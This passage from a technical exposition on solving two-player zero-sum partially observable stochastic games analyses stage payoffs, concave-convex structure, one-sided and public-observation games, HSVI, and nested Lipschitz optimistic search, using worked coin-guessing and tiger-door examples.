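The left-hand side is the true stage payoff, with one $q$ for both cases. The right-hand side is the matrix prediction, with a separate best guess for each case. The inequality is strict for $0<p<1$ because the best guess against heads is the worst against tails. At $p=2/5$ the difference is 6/5, which is how much player 1 gains from keeping the coin hidden.

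Adding more rows to the matrix does not help. Suppose it also lists the rule $p=1/2$, with its correct payoff of 0. A lottery that picks "always heads" or "always tails" with equal probability leads to the same play as this rule if player 2 doesn't learn the result, but its payoff computed from the matrix is −1. Buffet and colleagues point out that a mixture of two moves in the planner's game is equivalent to another move already available. In a matrix game, by contrast, the payoff of a mixture of rows is always the weighted average of the rows' payoffs.

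The error grows with the number of stages. With $H$ stages and no discounting, the repeated pennies game is worth $(H-1)/5$, or 1/5 per guess, but a solver that used a matrix of pure rules at every stage would get $-(H-1)$. For ten stages, that is −9 instead of 1.8. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) reports values of 0.60, 0.80, 1.20 and 1.80 for horizons of 4, 5, 7 and 10, which match the formula. Two methods gave these same values: CFR+, which works on the whole game tree, and a dynamic-programming method that works stage by stage without a matrix of pure rules.

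### When a stage does have a matrix

The last stage always has a payoff matrix, and an earlier stage can lack one only when there is private information. A stage whose actions and results both players observe, as in Shapley's games, has one. If the coin in the pennies game lay face up, player 2 could respond to each side separately, the payoff would be $-p-(1-p)=-1$ for every $p$, and the matrix would be right. More generally, Escudie and colleagues prove that the value is an average over public histories, each with its own subproblem.

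Poker has both public and private information. Everyone sees whether a player bets or checks, so the game splits into one subproblem after a bet and another after a check. But what the opponent can infer about the player's hidden cards from a bet depends on how often the player bets with weak hands. Betting with a strong hand is worth more if the opponent expects bluffs, so it has no fixed payoff.

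A stage also has a matrix if the same later play is optimal whatever rules the players choose now. The later rules then act as constants, and the payoff is linear in each current rule. This happens in the agreement example if the minimiser names its number at the first stage. Whatever the probabilities are, the maximiser does best to repeat its first number. If the maximiser names 1 with probability $p$ and the minimiser with probability $y$, the stage payoff is

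$$py+(1-p)(1-y),$$

which is a matrix game with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its value is 1/2, as it should be.

If the minimiser instead names its number at the second stage, it chooses the number less likely to match. The payoff of the first stage is then $\min(p,1-p)$. Both pure rules give a payoff of 0, so a matrix also gives 0, but the true maximum is 1/2, at $p=1/2$.

### The "abnormal-form" argument

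In a matrix game, also called a normal-form game, averaging the entries of a payoff matrix over pure decision rules gives the payoff of any randomised rules. Buffet and colleagues ask whether the single-stage game has this form. Because the expected payoff is multilinear, they suggest that the stage payoff may be neither bilinear nor even concave-convex. They conclude that the stage is "possibly" an "abnormal-form game", to which von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply, and that the usual linear program cannot solve it.

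Their conclusion about the linear program is right, but multilinearity is weak evidence for it, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stage to lack a payoff matrix. In the two-stage pennies game, each player makes only one choice that matters, so the payoff of the whole game is bilinear, but the stage payoff still has a kink at $p=2/5$. In the agreement example, the maximiser makes two choices and the payoff is multilinear in its strategy, but the first stage has a payoff matrix if the minimiser moves in that stage.

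For any fixed later strategies, the payoff is linear in each player's current rule. $Q^*$ is the payoff under the best later strategies for each occupancy state. Those strategies can change with the current rules, so $Q^*$ can switch from one linear function to another. In the pennies game, it switches from $3p-1$ to $1-2p$.

The pennies example therefore proves that bilinearity can fail, which the general argument only makes plausible. Its payoff, $\min(3p-1,1-2p)$, is still concave in $p$, so the example doesn't prove that concavity can fail. Some of this concavity remains in every zero-sum POSG. In their later paper, Delage and colleagues call the stage payoff non-linear, without the "possibly".

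Wiggers and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. A Bayesian game needs a fixed reward for each combination of private histories and actions. They note that no such reward function exists for the stages before the last, so only the last stage is a Bayesian game. Likewise, in the table for the pennies game, the payoff for hidden heads changes with $p$.

A linear program can still solve the pennies game if its columns are player 2's later guesses. But this adds player 2's later plans to the stage, and in a longer game the program would again cover everything that remains to be played.

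### The stage still has a value

Without bilinearity, von Neumann's theorem does not show that the maximin and minimax values of a stage are equal. If they differed, dynamic programming would have two candidate values to pass back to the previous stage. Buffet and colleagues prove that they are always equal, by going back to mixed strategies.

The rest of the game has a value from any occupancy state $o$. For fixed past strategies that lead to $o$, each player can choose any lottery over complete plans that agrees with its past strategy before stage $t$. Any weighted average of two such lotteries also agrees with the past strategy, so these lotteries form a convex set. The expected payoff from stage $t$ onwards is linear in each player's lottery, so the value $V^*_t(o)$ exists by von Neumann's theorem. A version of Kuhn's theorem for games that start at $o$ then gives the same value for behavioural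 strategies.

For the stage itself, let $\mu^1$ and $\mu^2$ be the players' strategies after stage $t$, and let

$$F=r(o,\beta^1,\beta^2)+\gamma\,V_{t+1}\big(T(o,\beta^1,\beta^2),\mu^1,\mu^2\big)$$

be the total payoff from stage $t$ onwards. The maximin value of the stage is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\beta^1}\min_{\beta^2}Q^*_t(o,\beta^1,\beta^2)
&=\max_{\beta^1}\min_{\beta^2}\max_{\mu^1}\min_{\mu^2}F\\
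&=\max_{\beta^1}\min_{\beta^2}\min_{\mu^2}\max_{\mu^1}F\\
&=\max_{\beta^1}\min_{(\beta^2,\mu^2)}\max_{\mu^1}F\\
&=\max_{\beta^1}\max_{\mu^1}\min_{(\beta^2,\mu^2)}F\\
&=\max_{(\beta^1,\mu^1)}\min_{(\beta^2,\mu^2)}F=V^*_t(o).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line expands $V^*_{t+1}$ into a maximum and a minimum over later strategies. The reward at stage $t$ doesn't depend on those strategies, so it can move inside both operators. With both current rules fixed, the rest of the game has a value, so the second line can swap the last two operators. The two minimisations are now next to each other, and the third line merges them into the minimiser's choice of one complete strategy from stage $t$ onwards.

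The fourth line swaps a maximum and a minimum again, this time with only $\beta^1$ fixed. The maximiser chooses its strategy for the later stages, and the minimiser chooses its whole strategy from stage $t$. Von Neumann's theorem allows the swap because, with $\beta^1$ fixed, the payoff is linear in lotteries over the minimiser's complete plans and in lotteries over the maximiser's plans for the later stages. It is not linear in the minimiser's action probabilities, because the minimiser now acts at several stages. Some of the maximiser's later histories may be impossible under a given $\beta^2$, but what it would do there does not affect the payoff, so its set of options can stay the same for every $\beta^2$. The last line merges the two maximisations.

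Repeating these steps with the players swapped shows that the minimax value of the stage is also $V^*_t(o)$. A maximin rule and a minimax rule therefore form an equilibrium of the single-stage game, even though that game may not have a payoff matrix.

The formula for $Q^*$ assumes optimal play from the next occupancy state, as if both players learned each other's decision rules after every stage. Wiggers and colleagues assume that past rules are public. Delage and colleagues object that this is reasonable for teammates, who want to coordinate, but not for opponents, who want to deceive each other. The proof shows that the assumption does not change the value. In the pennies game, player 1 still gets 1/5 if it announces that it hides heads with probability 2/5, but it would get −1 if it announced which side it had hidden.

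The proof uses Kuhn's theorem, which requires perfect recall. For teams without perfect recall, the maximin and minimax values of a stage can differ, as they do in the agreement example when the minimiser moves first.

### The Bellman equation

Because the stage has a value, the values at successive stages satisfy a Bellman equation:

$$V^*_t(o)=\max_{\beta^1}\min_{\beta^2}\Big[r(o,\beta^1,\beta^2)+\gamma\,V^*_{t+1}\big(T(o,\beta^1,\beta^2)\big)\Big],\qquad V^*_H=0,$$

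and the maximum and minimum may come in either order. In the repeated pennies game without discounting, it gives

$$V^*_t(p)=\min(3p-1,\;1-2p)+\frac{H-1-t}{5}$$

for every stage after the first. The first term is what the current guess is worth and the second is what remains from later coins. At each stage, player 1's new coin contributes $\max_{p'}\min(3p'-1,1-2p')=1/5$, which is where a matrix of pure rules would put −1.

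The equation determines the value, but using the rules it selects at each stage does not always produce a safe strategy. At $p=2/5$, for example, every guess is optimal for player 2 in the second-stage game. This includes guessing heads for certain, which player 1 could exploit by always hiding heads.

Computing the value is also harder than in Shapley's games, where a solver can fill in a table with one number per state. Here $V^*_{t+1}$ is a function on a continuum of occupancy states, and the current decision rules determine which of them comes next. Wiggers and colleagues point out that a solver therefore can't simply compute the last rules first, because the occupancy state they have to suit isn't known yet. It must represent the entire function or a good approximation to it.

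Two line segments are enough in the pennies game, but most games have no such short description. In their paper on policy iteration, Escudie and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the size of this space, not to the recursion. With two actions and two observations per player, the number of pairs of private histories grows by a factor of 16 at each stage. By the tenth stage of a game with three hidden states, an occupancy state can have about 206 billion entries, unless many of the histories are impossible or equivalent.

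## How much concavity and convexity the single stage keeps

The payoff of the first stage of the pennies game, $\min(3p-1,1-2p)$, is concave in $p$ even though the stage has no payoff matrix. In every zero-sum POSG, the payoff of any single stage is concave in the maximiser's decision rule and convex in the minimiser's. The proof starts from the shape of the value function $V^*_t$.

### Marginals and conditionals

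Wiggers and colleagues split an occupancy state into two factors. Player 1's marginal $m^1(h^1)$ is the probability that player 1 has the private history $h^1$. Its conditional $c^1(s,h^2\mid h^1)$ is the probability of the hidden state $s$ and the opponent's history $h^2$, given $h^1$. Together they give back the occupancy state:

$$o(s,h^1,h^2)=m^1(h^1)\,c^1(s,h^2\mid h^1).$$

The conditional is what player 1 could infer from its own history if it knew player 2's past decision rules. Player 2 has its own marginal $m^2$ and conditional $c^2$, and their product is the same occupancy state.

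Once player 1 has hidden the coin in the pennies game, player 1's marginal puts probability $p$ on "I hid heads" and $1-p$ on "I hid tails". Player 1's conditional is the same for every $p$, because hiding heads always leads to the state "heads hidden" and player 2 has only one possible history. Player 2's marginal puts probability 1 on that one history, and $p$ appears in player 2's conditional.

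### Why concealment makes the value concave

Wiggers and colleagues prove that $V^*_t$ is concave in the maximiser's marginal when the maximiser's conditional is fixed, and convex in the minimiser's marginal when the minimiser's conditional is fixed.

If two marginals for player 1 go with the same conditional, the value at their average is at least the average of their values. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between the two marginals. If both players learn the result, the game is worth the average of the two values. If neither learns it, the occupancy state is the average of the two occupancy states. Player 1 loses nothing by not knowing the result, because it already knows from its private history everything the toss could reveal about the hidden state and player 2's history. Player 2 may lose something, because the toss would have been evidence about player 1's history. Concealing the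 toss therefore can't hurt player 1 and may help it.

If the two marginals had different conditionals, the toss would be informative for player 1 too. Concealing it could then hurt either player, so the argument would fail.

A formal proof also gives the form of the function. Suppose player 2 commits to a strategy $\mu^2$ for the rest of the game. At each private history $h^1$, player 1 then faces a problem without an opponent. Let $\nu(h^1)$ be the most it can earn there, which depends on $\mu^2$ and $c^1$ but not on how likely $h^1$ was. Player 1 can choose its reply at each history separately, so its best reply earns $\sum_{h^1} m^1(h^1)\,\nu(h^1)$ in total, which is linear in the marginal. Player 2 picks the strategy that makes this smallest:

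$$V^*_t(m^1c^1)=\min_{\mu^2}\ \sum_{h^1}m^1(h^1)\,\nu_{\mu^2,c^1}(h^1).$$

A minimum of linear functions is concave. In the pennies game, a guess of heads gives $\nu=2$ after heads and $\nu=-1$ after tails, so its line is $3p-1$. A guess of tails gives the line $1-2p$.

For each conditional, player 2 needs only finitely many strategies $\mu^2$. Player 2's choice is a linear program in which the marginal $m^1$ appears only in the objective, and a linear program with a bounded solution has an optimum at one of the finitely many corners of its feasible set. The value is therefore piecewise linear in the marginal.

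Game theorists had already proved similar results for repeated games in which chance draws a state once and the players then take turns, seeing each other's actions. Wiggers and colleagues note that those proofs depend on the fixed state and the turn-taking, so they don't cover POSGs.

### No single shape over all occupancy states

In a mirror image of the pennies game, player 2 hides heads with probability $r$, player 1 guesses a stage later, and all payoffs change sign. Player 1 earns $1-3r$ by guessing heads and $2r-1$ by guessing tails, so the value after the coin is hidden is $\max(1-3r,2r-1)$. This value is convex in $r$, the minimiser's marginal.

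Now let the players play both games at once, each hiding a coin at the first stage and guessing the other's at the second. The value at the second stage is

$$V^*_1(p,r)=\min(3p-1,\,1-2p)+\max(1-3r,\,2r-1).$$

When $r=2/5$, $V^*_1$ rises from −6/5 at $p=0$ to 0 at $p=2/5$, then falls back to −6/5 at $p=1$. When $p=2/5$, it falls from 6/5 at $r=0$ to 0 at $r=2/5$, then rises back to 6/5 at $r=1$. Both paths are straight lines through the space of occupancy states, so $V^*_1$ is neither concave nor convex on that space.

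The value can even be neither along a single line. In an example from Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs*, two players stand before a door that hides a treasure with probability $b$ and a tiger otherwise. Each player either listens or opens. The maximiser gets 1 if both listen, 2 if both open and find the treasure, −2 if both open and find the tiger, and 0 if they choose differently. Neither player knows anything about the door beyond $b$, so this is a matrix game with 1 and $4b-2$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its value is

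$$V^*(b)=0\ \text{ for } b\le\tfrac12,\qquad V^*(b)=\frac{4b-2}{4b-1}\ \text{ for } b>\tfrac12 .$$

$V^*$ is not concave in $b$, because its value at $b=1/2$ is 0, while its values at $b=0$ and $b=1$ (0 and 2/3) average 1/3. It is not convex either, because its value at $b=3/4$ is 1/2, while its values at $b=1/2$ and $b=1$ (0 and 2/3) average 1/3. The theorem about marginals doesn't apply here because each player has only one possible history, so both marginals are trivial and $b$ is part of the conditionals. For $b>1/2$ the graph is curved, so no finite set of straight pieces reproduces it exactly.

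If both players maximized the same payoff, they would choose the better of listening together and opening together, and the value would be $\max(1,4b-2)$, which is convex in $b$. Cunha and colleagues give a short proof that the value is convex over all occupancy states whenever the players share one payoff.

### Convexity in another set of coordinates

Cunha and colleagues also look for coordinates in which the value of a zero-sum game is convex. They write an occupancy state as a mixture of one player's private occupancy states, weighted by the probabilities of that player's private histories. Each private occupancy state is the distribution over everything the player doesn't know, given one of those histories. In these coordinates, the value is convex if the private occupancy states are the minimiser's, and concave if they are the maximiser's.

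This is close to the earlier theorem, since the weights are the player's marginal and the private occupancy states are its conditional. But histories with the same private occupancy state can now share a weight, because a player's best-reply value depends on what it knows, not on how it learned it. In the repeated pennies game, for example, all of player 2's histories at a given stage can share one weight.

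Cunha and colleagues describe their convexity results as stronger than earlier ones, but they note that convexity in the weights does not show how the value changes with $b$ in the tiger game, where each player has a single private occupancy state with weight 1. For the ordinary coordinates, they prove only that $V^*$ is a maximum of concave functions, which is useful when a solver splits a stage into two successive choices.

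### The single-stage game is concave-convex

The shape of $V^*_{t+1}$ carries over to the payoff of stage $t$ because a player's current rule affects its next marginal and conditional differently. Summing the next occupancy state over everything player 1 does not know gives its next marginal:

$$m^1_{t+1}(h^1,a^1,z^1)=\beta^1(a^1\mid h^1)\sum_{s,h^2,a^2,s',z^2}\beta^2(a^2\mid h^2)\,P(s',z^1,z^2\mid s,a^1,a^2)\,o_t(s,h^1,h^2).$$

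This marginal is linear in player 1's rule $\beta^1$. The next conditional is the next occupancy state divided by the marginal. Both contain the factor $\beta^1(a^1\mid h^1)$, which cancels, so the conditional does not depend on $\beta^1$. Intuitively, player 1 knows which action it took and learns nothing more from how likely it was to take it. If the action has probability zero, the same formula without the factor defines a conditional, which has zero weight. Delage and colleagues prove that the marginal is linear, and they take the result that the conditional does not depend on $\beta^1$ from Wiggers's 2015 master's thesis.

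The stage payoff $Q^*_t$ is the expected reward plus $\gamma\,V^*_{t+1}(m^1_{t+1}c^1_{t+1})$. When player 2's rule is fixed, the expected reward and the marginal $m^1_{t+1}$ are both linear in player 1's rule $\beta^1$, and the conditional $c^1_{t+1}$ does not depend on $\beta^1$. Since $V^*_{t+1}$ is concave in the marginal for a given conditional, $Q^*_t$ is concave in $\beta^1$. The same argument with the players swapped shows that $Q^*_t$ is convex in $\beta^2$. The single-stage game is therefore concave-convex, but it need not be bilinear.

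When the players play both pennies games at once, for example, the first-stage payoff is the function $V^*_1(p,r)$ above, with player 1 choosing $p$ and player 2 choosing $r$. This function has a saddle point at $p=r=2/5$, where its value is 0. A matrix of pure rules would have 0 in all four entries because the errors from the two games cancel. It would give the right value by coincidence, but it would also make every rule look optimal, including always hiding tails, which guarantees a player only −6/5.

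Results available in 2020 already implied that the stage is concave-convex. These were the lemma from the 2015 thesis, the 2016 theorem about marginals, and a proof by Buffet and colleagues that the next occupancy state is linear in each rule. That proof is in their 2020 paper introducing the "abnormal-form" game, where they wrote that they lacked "any convexity/concavity property" for the stage. Delage and colleagues later used part of the concave-convex property, namely that player 1's guarantee $\min_{\beta^2}Q^*_t$ is concave in player 1's current rule.

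A stage differs from a whole strategy because later rules adjust to the current one. In the agreement example with the minimiser moving second, local search over whole strategies can stall at "always name 0". The first stage's payoff, $\min(p,1-p)$, is calculated with the best second rule, so it rises as $p$ moves away from 0. Because every stage payoff is concave in the maximiser's rule, local search on a single stage cannot stall in this way. Sion's theorem also applies directly to the stage, which gives another proof that the stage has a value.

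### Why perfect recall matters here too

The stage payoff is concave in player 1's rule, even though player 1 also chooses its later rules to maximise the payoff and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Perfect recall prevents this convexity.

Take the agreement example with the minimiser naming its number at the first stage, and suppose it names 1 with probability $y$. For a maximiser who remembers its first number, the stage payoff is $py+(1-p)(1-y)$, which is linear in $p$. A maximiser who has forgotten its first number has to use one rule for both cases, and earns

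$$\max\big(py,\;(1-p)(1-y)\big).$$

For $y=1/2$ this is 1/2 at $p=0$ and $p=1$ but 1/4 at $p=1/2$, so it is convex in $p$ and not concave. With perfect recall, the payoff is a weighted sum of separate maxima, one for each private history, with weights linear in the current rule. Without perfect recall, the payoff is a single maximum over replies, where the same reply has to be used at several histories.

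### Why a linear program for the stage is still large

A linear program can include a concave function made of flat pieces, with one constraint for each piece. For player 1's guarantee, each piece comes from a strategy that player 2 could follow from the current stage to the end of the game, and there can be a great many such strategies.

Suppose player 1 secretly picks a number from 1 to 10, and player 2 has ten further stages. At stage $k$, player 2 may challenge the number $k$. A correct challenge costs player 1 9, a wrong one earns player 1 1, and player 2 sees no results until the end. If $p_k$ is the probability that player 1 picked $k$, the challenge is worth $(1-p_k)-9p_k=1-10p_k$ to player 1. Player 2 challenges the numbers whose probability exceeds 1/10, so without discounting the value is

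$$V^*(p)=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\min(0,\;1-10p_k).$$

The set of numbers that player 2 challenges can be any set except the empty set and the full set, and each gives a different linear piece, so there are $2^{10}-2=1022$ pieces. With 30 numbers, a payoff of −29 for a correct challenge and 30 further stages, there would be over a billion.

A better program for the ten-number game has an extra variable $v_k$ for each later stage:

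$$\text{maximise }\sum_k v_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_k\le 0,\quad v_k\le 1-10p_k,\quad \sum_k p_k=1,\quad p_k\ge0 .$$

The program has 20 variables and describes the same function, because it represents each of player 2's later decisions separately instead of listing every combination. It is small because one challenge has no effect on the next. In general, later decisions depend on what the players have done and seen, so the program becomes the sequence form for all the remaining stages. At the first stage, this is the program for the whole game, so working stage by stage saves no work.

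It is also difficult to reuse pieces from one computation in another, because a piece of $V^*_{t+1}$ is valid for one conditional, and player 1's next conditional changes with player 2's current rule. Delage and colleagues obtain bounds for other conditionals by adding a penalty that grows with the distance between the conditionals, though Cunha and colleagues caution that such bounds sometimes generalise poorly.

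### When one player knows more than the other

These difficulties shrink if a short belief can replace the occupancy state, as it can in a one-sided game, where one player sees the hidden state and everything the other player does and observes.

Suppose the minimiser is the better-informed player and knows the maximiser's private history. The game then splits into a separate subgame for each such history. Within a subgame, only the maximiser's belief about the hidden state matters for what follows. Both players can compute this belief from the maximiser's history and the minimiser's decision rules. With three hidden states, the belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1 at every stage, whereas an occupancy state keeps growing.

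Given the maximiser's history, the probability of each hidden state is the probability of what the minimiser privately knows. The maximiser's belief is therefore the minimiser's marginal, and the value is convex in it. If the maximiser is better informed instead, the value is concave in the minimiser's belief.

The tiger game illustrates both cases. Suppose only the minimiser can see what is behind the door, and the maximiser opens it with probability $a$. If there is a tiger, the minimiser opens the door, and the maximiser gets $-2a$. If there is a treasure, the minimiser picks the smaller of $1-a$ (by listening) and $2a$ (by opening). The maximiser's best choice is either $a=0$, which gives 0, or $a=1/3$, which gives $(4b-2)/3$, so the value is $\max\big(0,(4b-2)/3\big)$. If only the maximiser can see behind the door, a similar calculation gives $\min(2b,2/3)$.

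| Probability of treasure | Only the minimiser sees | Neither sees | Only the maximiser sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The value is convex when only the minimiser sees and concave when only the maximiser sees, and in both cases it consists of two linear pieces. When neither player sees, the value lies between these two and is neither convex nor concave. Giving one player more information therefore makes the game easier to solve but also changes its value.

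Karel Horák, Branislav Bošanský and Michal Pěchouček published a solver for one-sided games in 2017. It adapts heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a method for decision problems with hidden states and no opponent. HSVI keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value function, simulates play towards beliefs where the bounds are far apart, and tightens them there. This is effective because convexity lets each update improve the bounds at other beliefs too. One-sided games also suit security problems, where a defender may want a strategy that holds up against an attacker who knows everything.

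### When the evidence about each player is public

Both players can have secrets and still compute each other's beliefs. Horák and Bošanský (2019), in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, study games in which each player has a state that only it sees. Actions are private too, but every signal about a player's state or action is public. In a patrolling game, for example, the defender's position could be its private state, and an alarm that both sides hear could be a public signal.

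In such a game, player 2's belief about player 1's state depends only on the public signals and player 1's decision rules, so player 1 can compute it too. If a player also received private signals about its opponent, the opponent would need a belief about that player's belief, and so on without end. Horák and Bošanský call these nested beliefs and design their class of games to avoid them. They also assume that the two initial private states are independent, which excludes hands dealt from one deck, since a card in one hand cannot be in the other.

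Two short distributions, $m^1$ over player 1's private states and $m^2$ over player 2's, now replace the occupancy state. In the game of two hidden coins, for example, they are $p$ and $r$. Horák and Bošanský prove that the value is convex in the maximiser's belief and concave in the minimiser's. This agrees with the theorem about marginals, because the maximiser's belief is about the minimiser's state and is therefore $m^2$. Buffet and colleagues' summary of Wiggers's theorem, which calls the value convex for the maximiser, is also correct only if it refers to beliefs.

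Neither belief on its own gives a convex or concave function of the pair, so the usual HSVI bounds don't work. Horák and Bošanský build their lower bound from stored pairs $(d_k,\alpha_k)$. Here $d_k$ is a distribution over player 1's private states, and $\alpha_k$ has one number for each private state of player 2, such that

$$\sum_{s^2}m^2(s^2)\,\alpha_k(s^2)\le V^*(d_k,m^2)\quad\text{for every } m^2 .$$

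A strategy for player 1 provides such a pair, where $\alpha_k(s^2)$ is the strategy's payoff against player 2's best reply from $s^2$. Because the value is concave in $m^1$, a weighted average of stored pairs gives a valid lower bound at the same weighted average of their $d_k$. The lower bound at $(m^1,m^2)$ is the highest bound that any such average gives there.

For the original pennies game, storing only $p=0$ and $p=1$ gives a bound of −1 for every $p$, the same as the matrix of pure rules. Adding $p=2/5$, where the value is 1/5, makes the bound exact everywhere. A lottery over "always heads" and "always tails" still gets −1, but the program can now represent the same $p$ using the new point, which gives the correct payoff.

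The program for one stage is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad &\sum_{s^2}m^2(s^2)\,v(s^2)\\
\text{subject to}\quad &v(s^2)\le\sum_{s^1,a^1}m^1(s^1)\,\beta^1(a^1\mid s^1)\,r(s^1,s^2,a^1,a^2)\\
&\qquad+\gamma\sum_{z^1,z^2,t^2}Z^1(z^1\mid s^2,a^2)\,P^2(t^2\mid s^2,a^2,z^1,z^2)\sum_k\lambda^{z^1z^2}_k\alpha_k(t^2),\\
&\sum_k\lambda^{z^1z^2}_k d_k(t^1)=\sum_{s^1,a^1}m^1(s^1)\,\beta^1(a^1\mid s^1)\,Z^2(z^2\mid s^1,a^1)\,P^1(t^1\mid s^1,a^1,z^1,z^2),
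\end{aligned}$$

with $\lambda\ge0$ and $\beta^1(\cdot\mid s^1)$ a probability distribution for each $s^1$. The first constraint applies for every $s^2$ and $a^2$, and the other for every pair of signals and every next state $t^1$ of player 1. $Z^i$ gives the probability of the public signal $z^i$, which is about the opponent of player $i$, and $P^i$ gives the probability of player $i$'s next private state.

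As in the program for the last stage of a POSG, $v(s^2)$ is what player 1 guarantees if player 2's private state is $s^2$, and each constraint on it covers one reply by player 2. The equation connects the current rule to later play by requiring the stored distributions to average to player 1's next marginal. Normalizing that marginal means dividing by the probability of the signal $z^2$, which would make the program nonlinear because this probability depends on $\beta^1$. Horák and Bošanský avoid the division by letting the weights $\lambda^{z^1z^2}_k$ add up to this probability instead of to 1.

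The program grows as the solver stores more pairs during the search, but its size does not depend on the number of past stages or histories. Suppose each player has ten private states, four actions and three possible signals, and the solver has stored 100 pairs. The program then has 950 variables (40 action probabilities, 900 weights and 10 values $v(s^2)$) and 140 constraints, not counting the conditions that variables be non-negative.

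Horák and Bošanský prove that their version of HSVI converges to the value within any chosen error, and they test it on a patrolling game and a laser-tag game. Their algorithm closely approximated the values of games with hundreds of states and no fixed end, in which both players had private information. Delage and colleagues' HSVI for general POSGs allows private signals and correlated states but handles only much smaller problems. On a game with four hidden states and six stages, its upper and lower bounds still differed by about 46% of the largest possible gap after an hour.

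## Nested search for the maximin and minimax values

In 2020, Buffet and colleagues proposed a way to solve the single-stage game that assumes only that the payoff cannot change faster than a known rate. It does not use the fact that the payoff is concave-convex. An outer search looks for player 1's best decision rule, and for each rule it tries, an inner search looks for player 2's best reply. This works in principle for every finite-horizon zero-sum POSG, but the computation required grows very rapidly after a few stages.

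### How fast the payoff can change

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant $\lambda$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ changes its value by at most $\lambda d$. For a function of one variable, this means its graph is nowhere steeper than $\lambda$. The stage payoff of the pennies game, $\min(3p-1,1-2p)$, has slopes 3 and −2, so its constant is 3.

In a general POSG, the constant follows from the range of the rewards and the number of stages left. Fix both players' strategies from stage $t$ onwards. The expected payoff is then an average over all combinations of hidden state and private histories, with the occupancy state as weights. Each term of the average lies between $h_t r_{\min}$ and $h_t r_{\max}$, where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards and $h_t=1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{H-t-1}$ is the discounted number of remaining stages. Moving a probability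 $\delta$ from one combination to another therefore changes the average by at most $\delta\,h_t(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$. The usual distance between occupancy states, the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, counts this move twice, once where the probability leaves and once where it arrives. The constant is thus

$$\lambda_t=\tfrac12\,h_t\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min}).$$

Delage and colleagues prove that $V^*_t$ has the same constant. If a change of occupancy state alters the payoff of every pair of strategies by at most some amount, it alters the maximin value by at most that amount.

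A change in player 1's current rule also moves probability around. If player 1 has two actions and changes the probability of the first by $\Delta_h$ at each private history $h$, it moves a total probability of $\sum_h m^1(h)\,|\Delta_h|$, where $m^1$ is its marginal. Adding the effects on the current reward and on later play shows that the stage payoff changes by at most

$$h_t\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\sum_h m^1(h)\,|\Delta_h| .$$

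In the pennies game, rewards range from −1 to 2 and occur only in the second stage, and player 1 has a single history when it hides the coin. The formula gives a constant of 3, which equals the steepest slope.

### Deterministic optimistic optimisation

Buffet and colleagues suggest using deterministic optimistic optimisation, or DOO, for both searches. Munos describes this algorithm in *Optimistic Optimization of a Deterministic Function without the Knowledge of its Smoothness*. To maximise a function with a known Lipschitz constant, it works as follows:

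1. Treat the whole domain as one cell and evaluate the function at its centre.
2. Give each cell an upper bound: the value at its centre plus the most that the function could rise between the centre and the edge.
3. Split the cell with the highest bound into smaller cells and evaluate the function at their centres.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the highest bound is close enough to the best value found.

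The maximum lies in one of the cells, and that cell's bound is at least as high as the maximum. The highest bound over all cells is therefore also at least as high, so the error in the best value found is at most its distance from that bound. Munos runs the algorithm for a fixed number of splits. The stopping rule in step 4 comes from Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), who study searches that must certify their accuracy in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*.

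For the pennies game, the domain is the interval from 0 to 1, and a cell of width $w$ has a bound $3w/2$ above its centre value. The first evaluation, at $p=1/2$, gives a value of 0 and a bound of 3/2. Three-way splits then proceed like this:

| Cell to split | New centres | Values | Upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 | −1/2, 0, −2/3 | 0, 1/2, −1/6 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 7/18, 1/2, 11/18 | 1/6, 0, −2/9 | 1/3, 1/6, −1/18 |
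| 1/3 to 4/9 | 19/54, 7/18, 23/54 | 1/18, 1/6, 4/27 | 1/9, 2/9, 11/54 |

After three splits, the best value found is 1/6 and the highest bound is 2/9, with the true maximum of 1/5 between them. This takes seven evaluations, because the middle cell of each split reuses the value at its parent's centre. A fourth split narrows the range to between 0.198 and 0.216.

The search is fast here because the payoff has a sharp peak. DOO never splits a cell whose bound is below 1/5. The bound of a cell of width $w$ can reach 1/5 only if the cell's centre is at most $w/2$ to the left of the peak or $3w/4$ to the right, and at most two centres fit in that range. Dividing the error by three therefore takes at most two more splits. Munos proves that the error shrinks exponentially whenever the assumed rate of change matches the shape of the function around its maximum.

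The bounds are wrong if the constant is too small, whereas an unnecessarily large constant only slows the search. Buffet and colleagues propose a refinement that can make it too small. Once a solver has upper and lower bounds on $V^*_t$, they would reduce $\lambda_t$ to half the difference between the highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound. In the pennies game, $V^*_1$ is always between −1 and 1/5, so tight bounds would reduce the constant to 3/5, or 6/5 when measured in $p$, but the payoff has a slope of 3. With the smaller constant, the same three splits would give an upper bound of 17/90, or about 0.189, which is below the true maximum. The refinement fails because bounds on $V^*$ apply only to optimal play, and the derivation of the constant needs limits that hold for every pair of strategies.

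### An inner search for each step of the outer search

Player 1's guarantee from a rule $\beta^1$ is

$$g(\beta^1)=\min_{\beta^2}Q^*_t(o,\beta^1,\beta^2),$$

and the maximin value is the maximum of $g$. The outer search maximises $g$ by DOO, and each evaluation of $g$ requires an inner search over player 2's rules. The inner search is the same algorithm turned upside down, with lower bounds instead of upper bounds.

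To find the maximin value within $\varepsilon$, each search can use a tolerance of $\varepsilon/2$. The inner search returns an estimate $\hat g$, the payoff against the best reply it has found. This can be too high, but by no more than $\varepsilon/2$. The outer search builds its bounds from $\hat g$ and stops at a rule $\hat\beta^1$ when the highest bound is at most $\varepsilon/2$ above $\hat g(\hat\beta^1)$. Then

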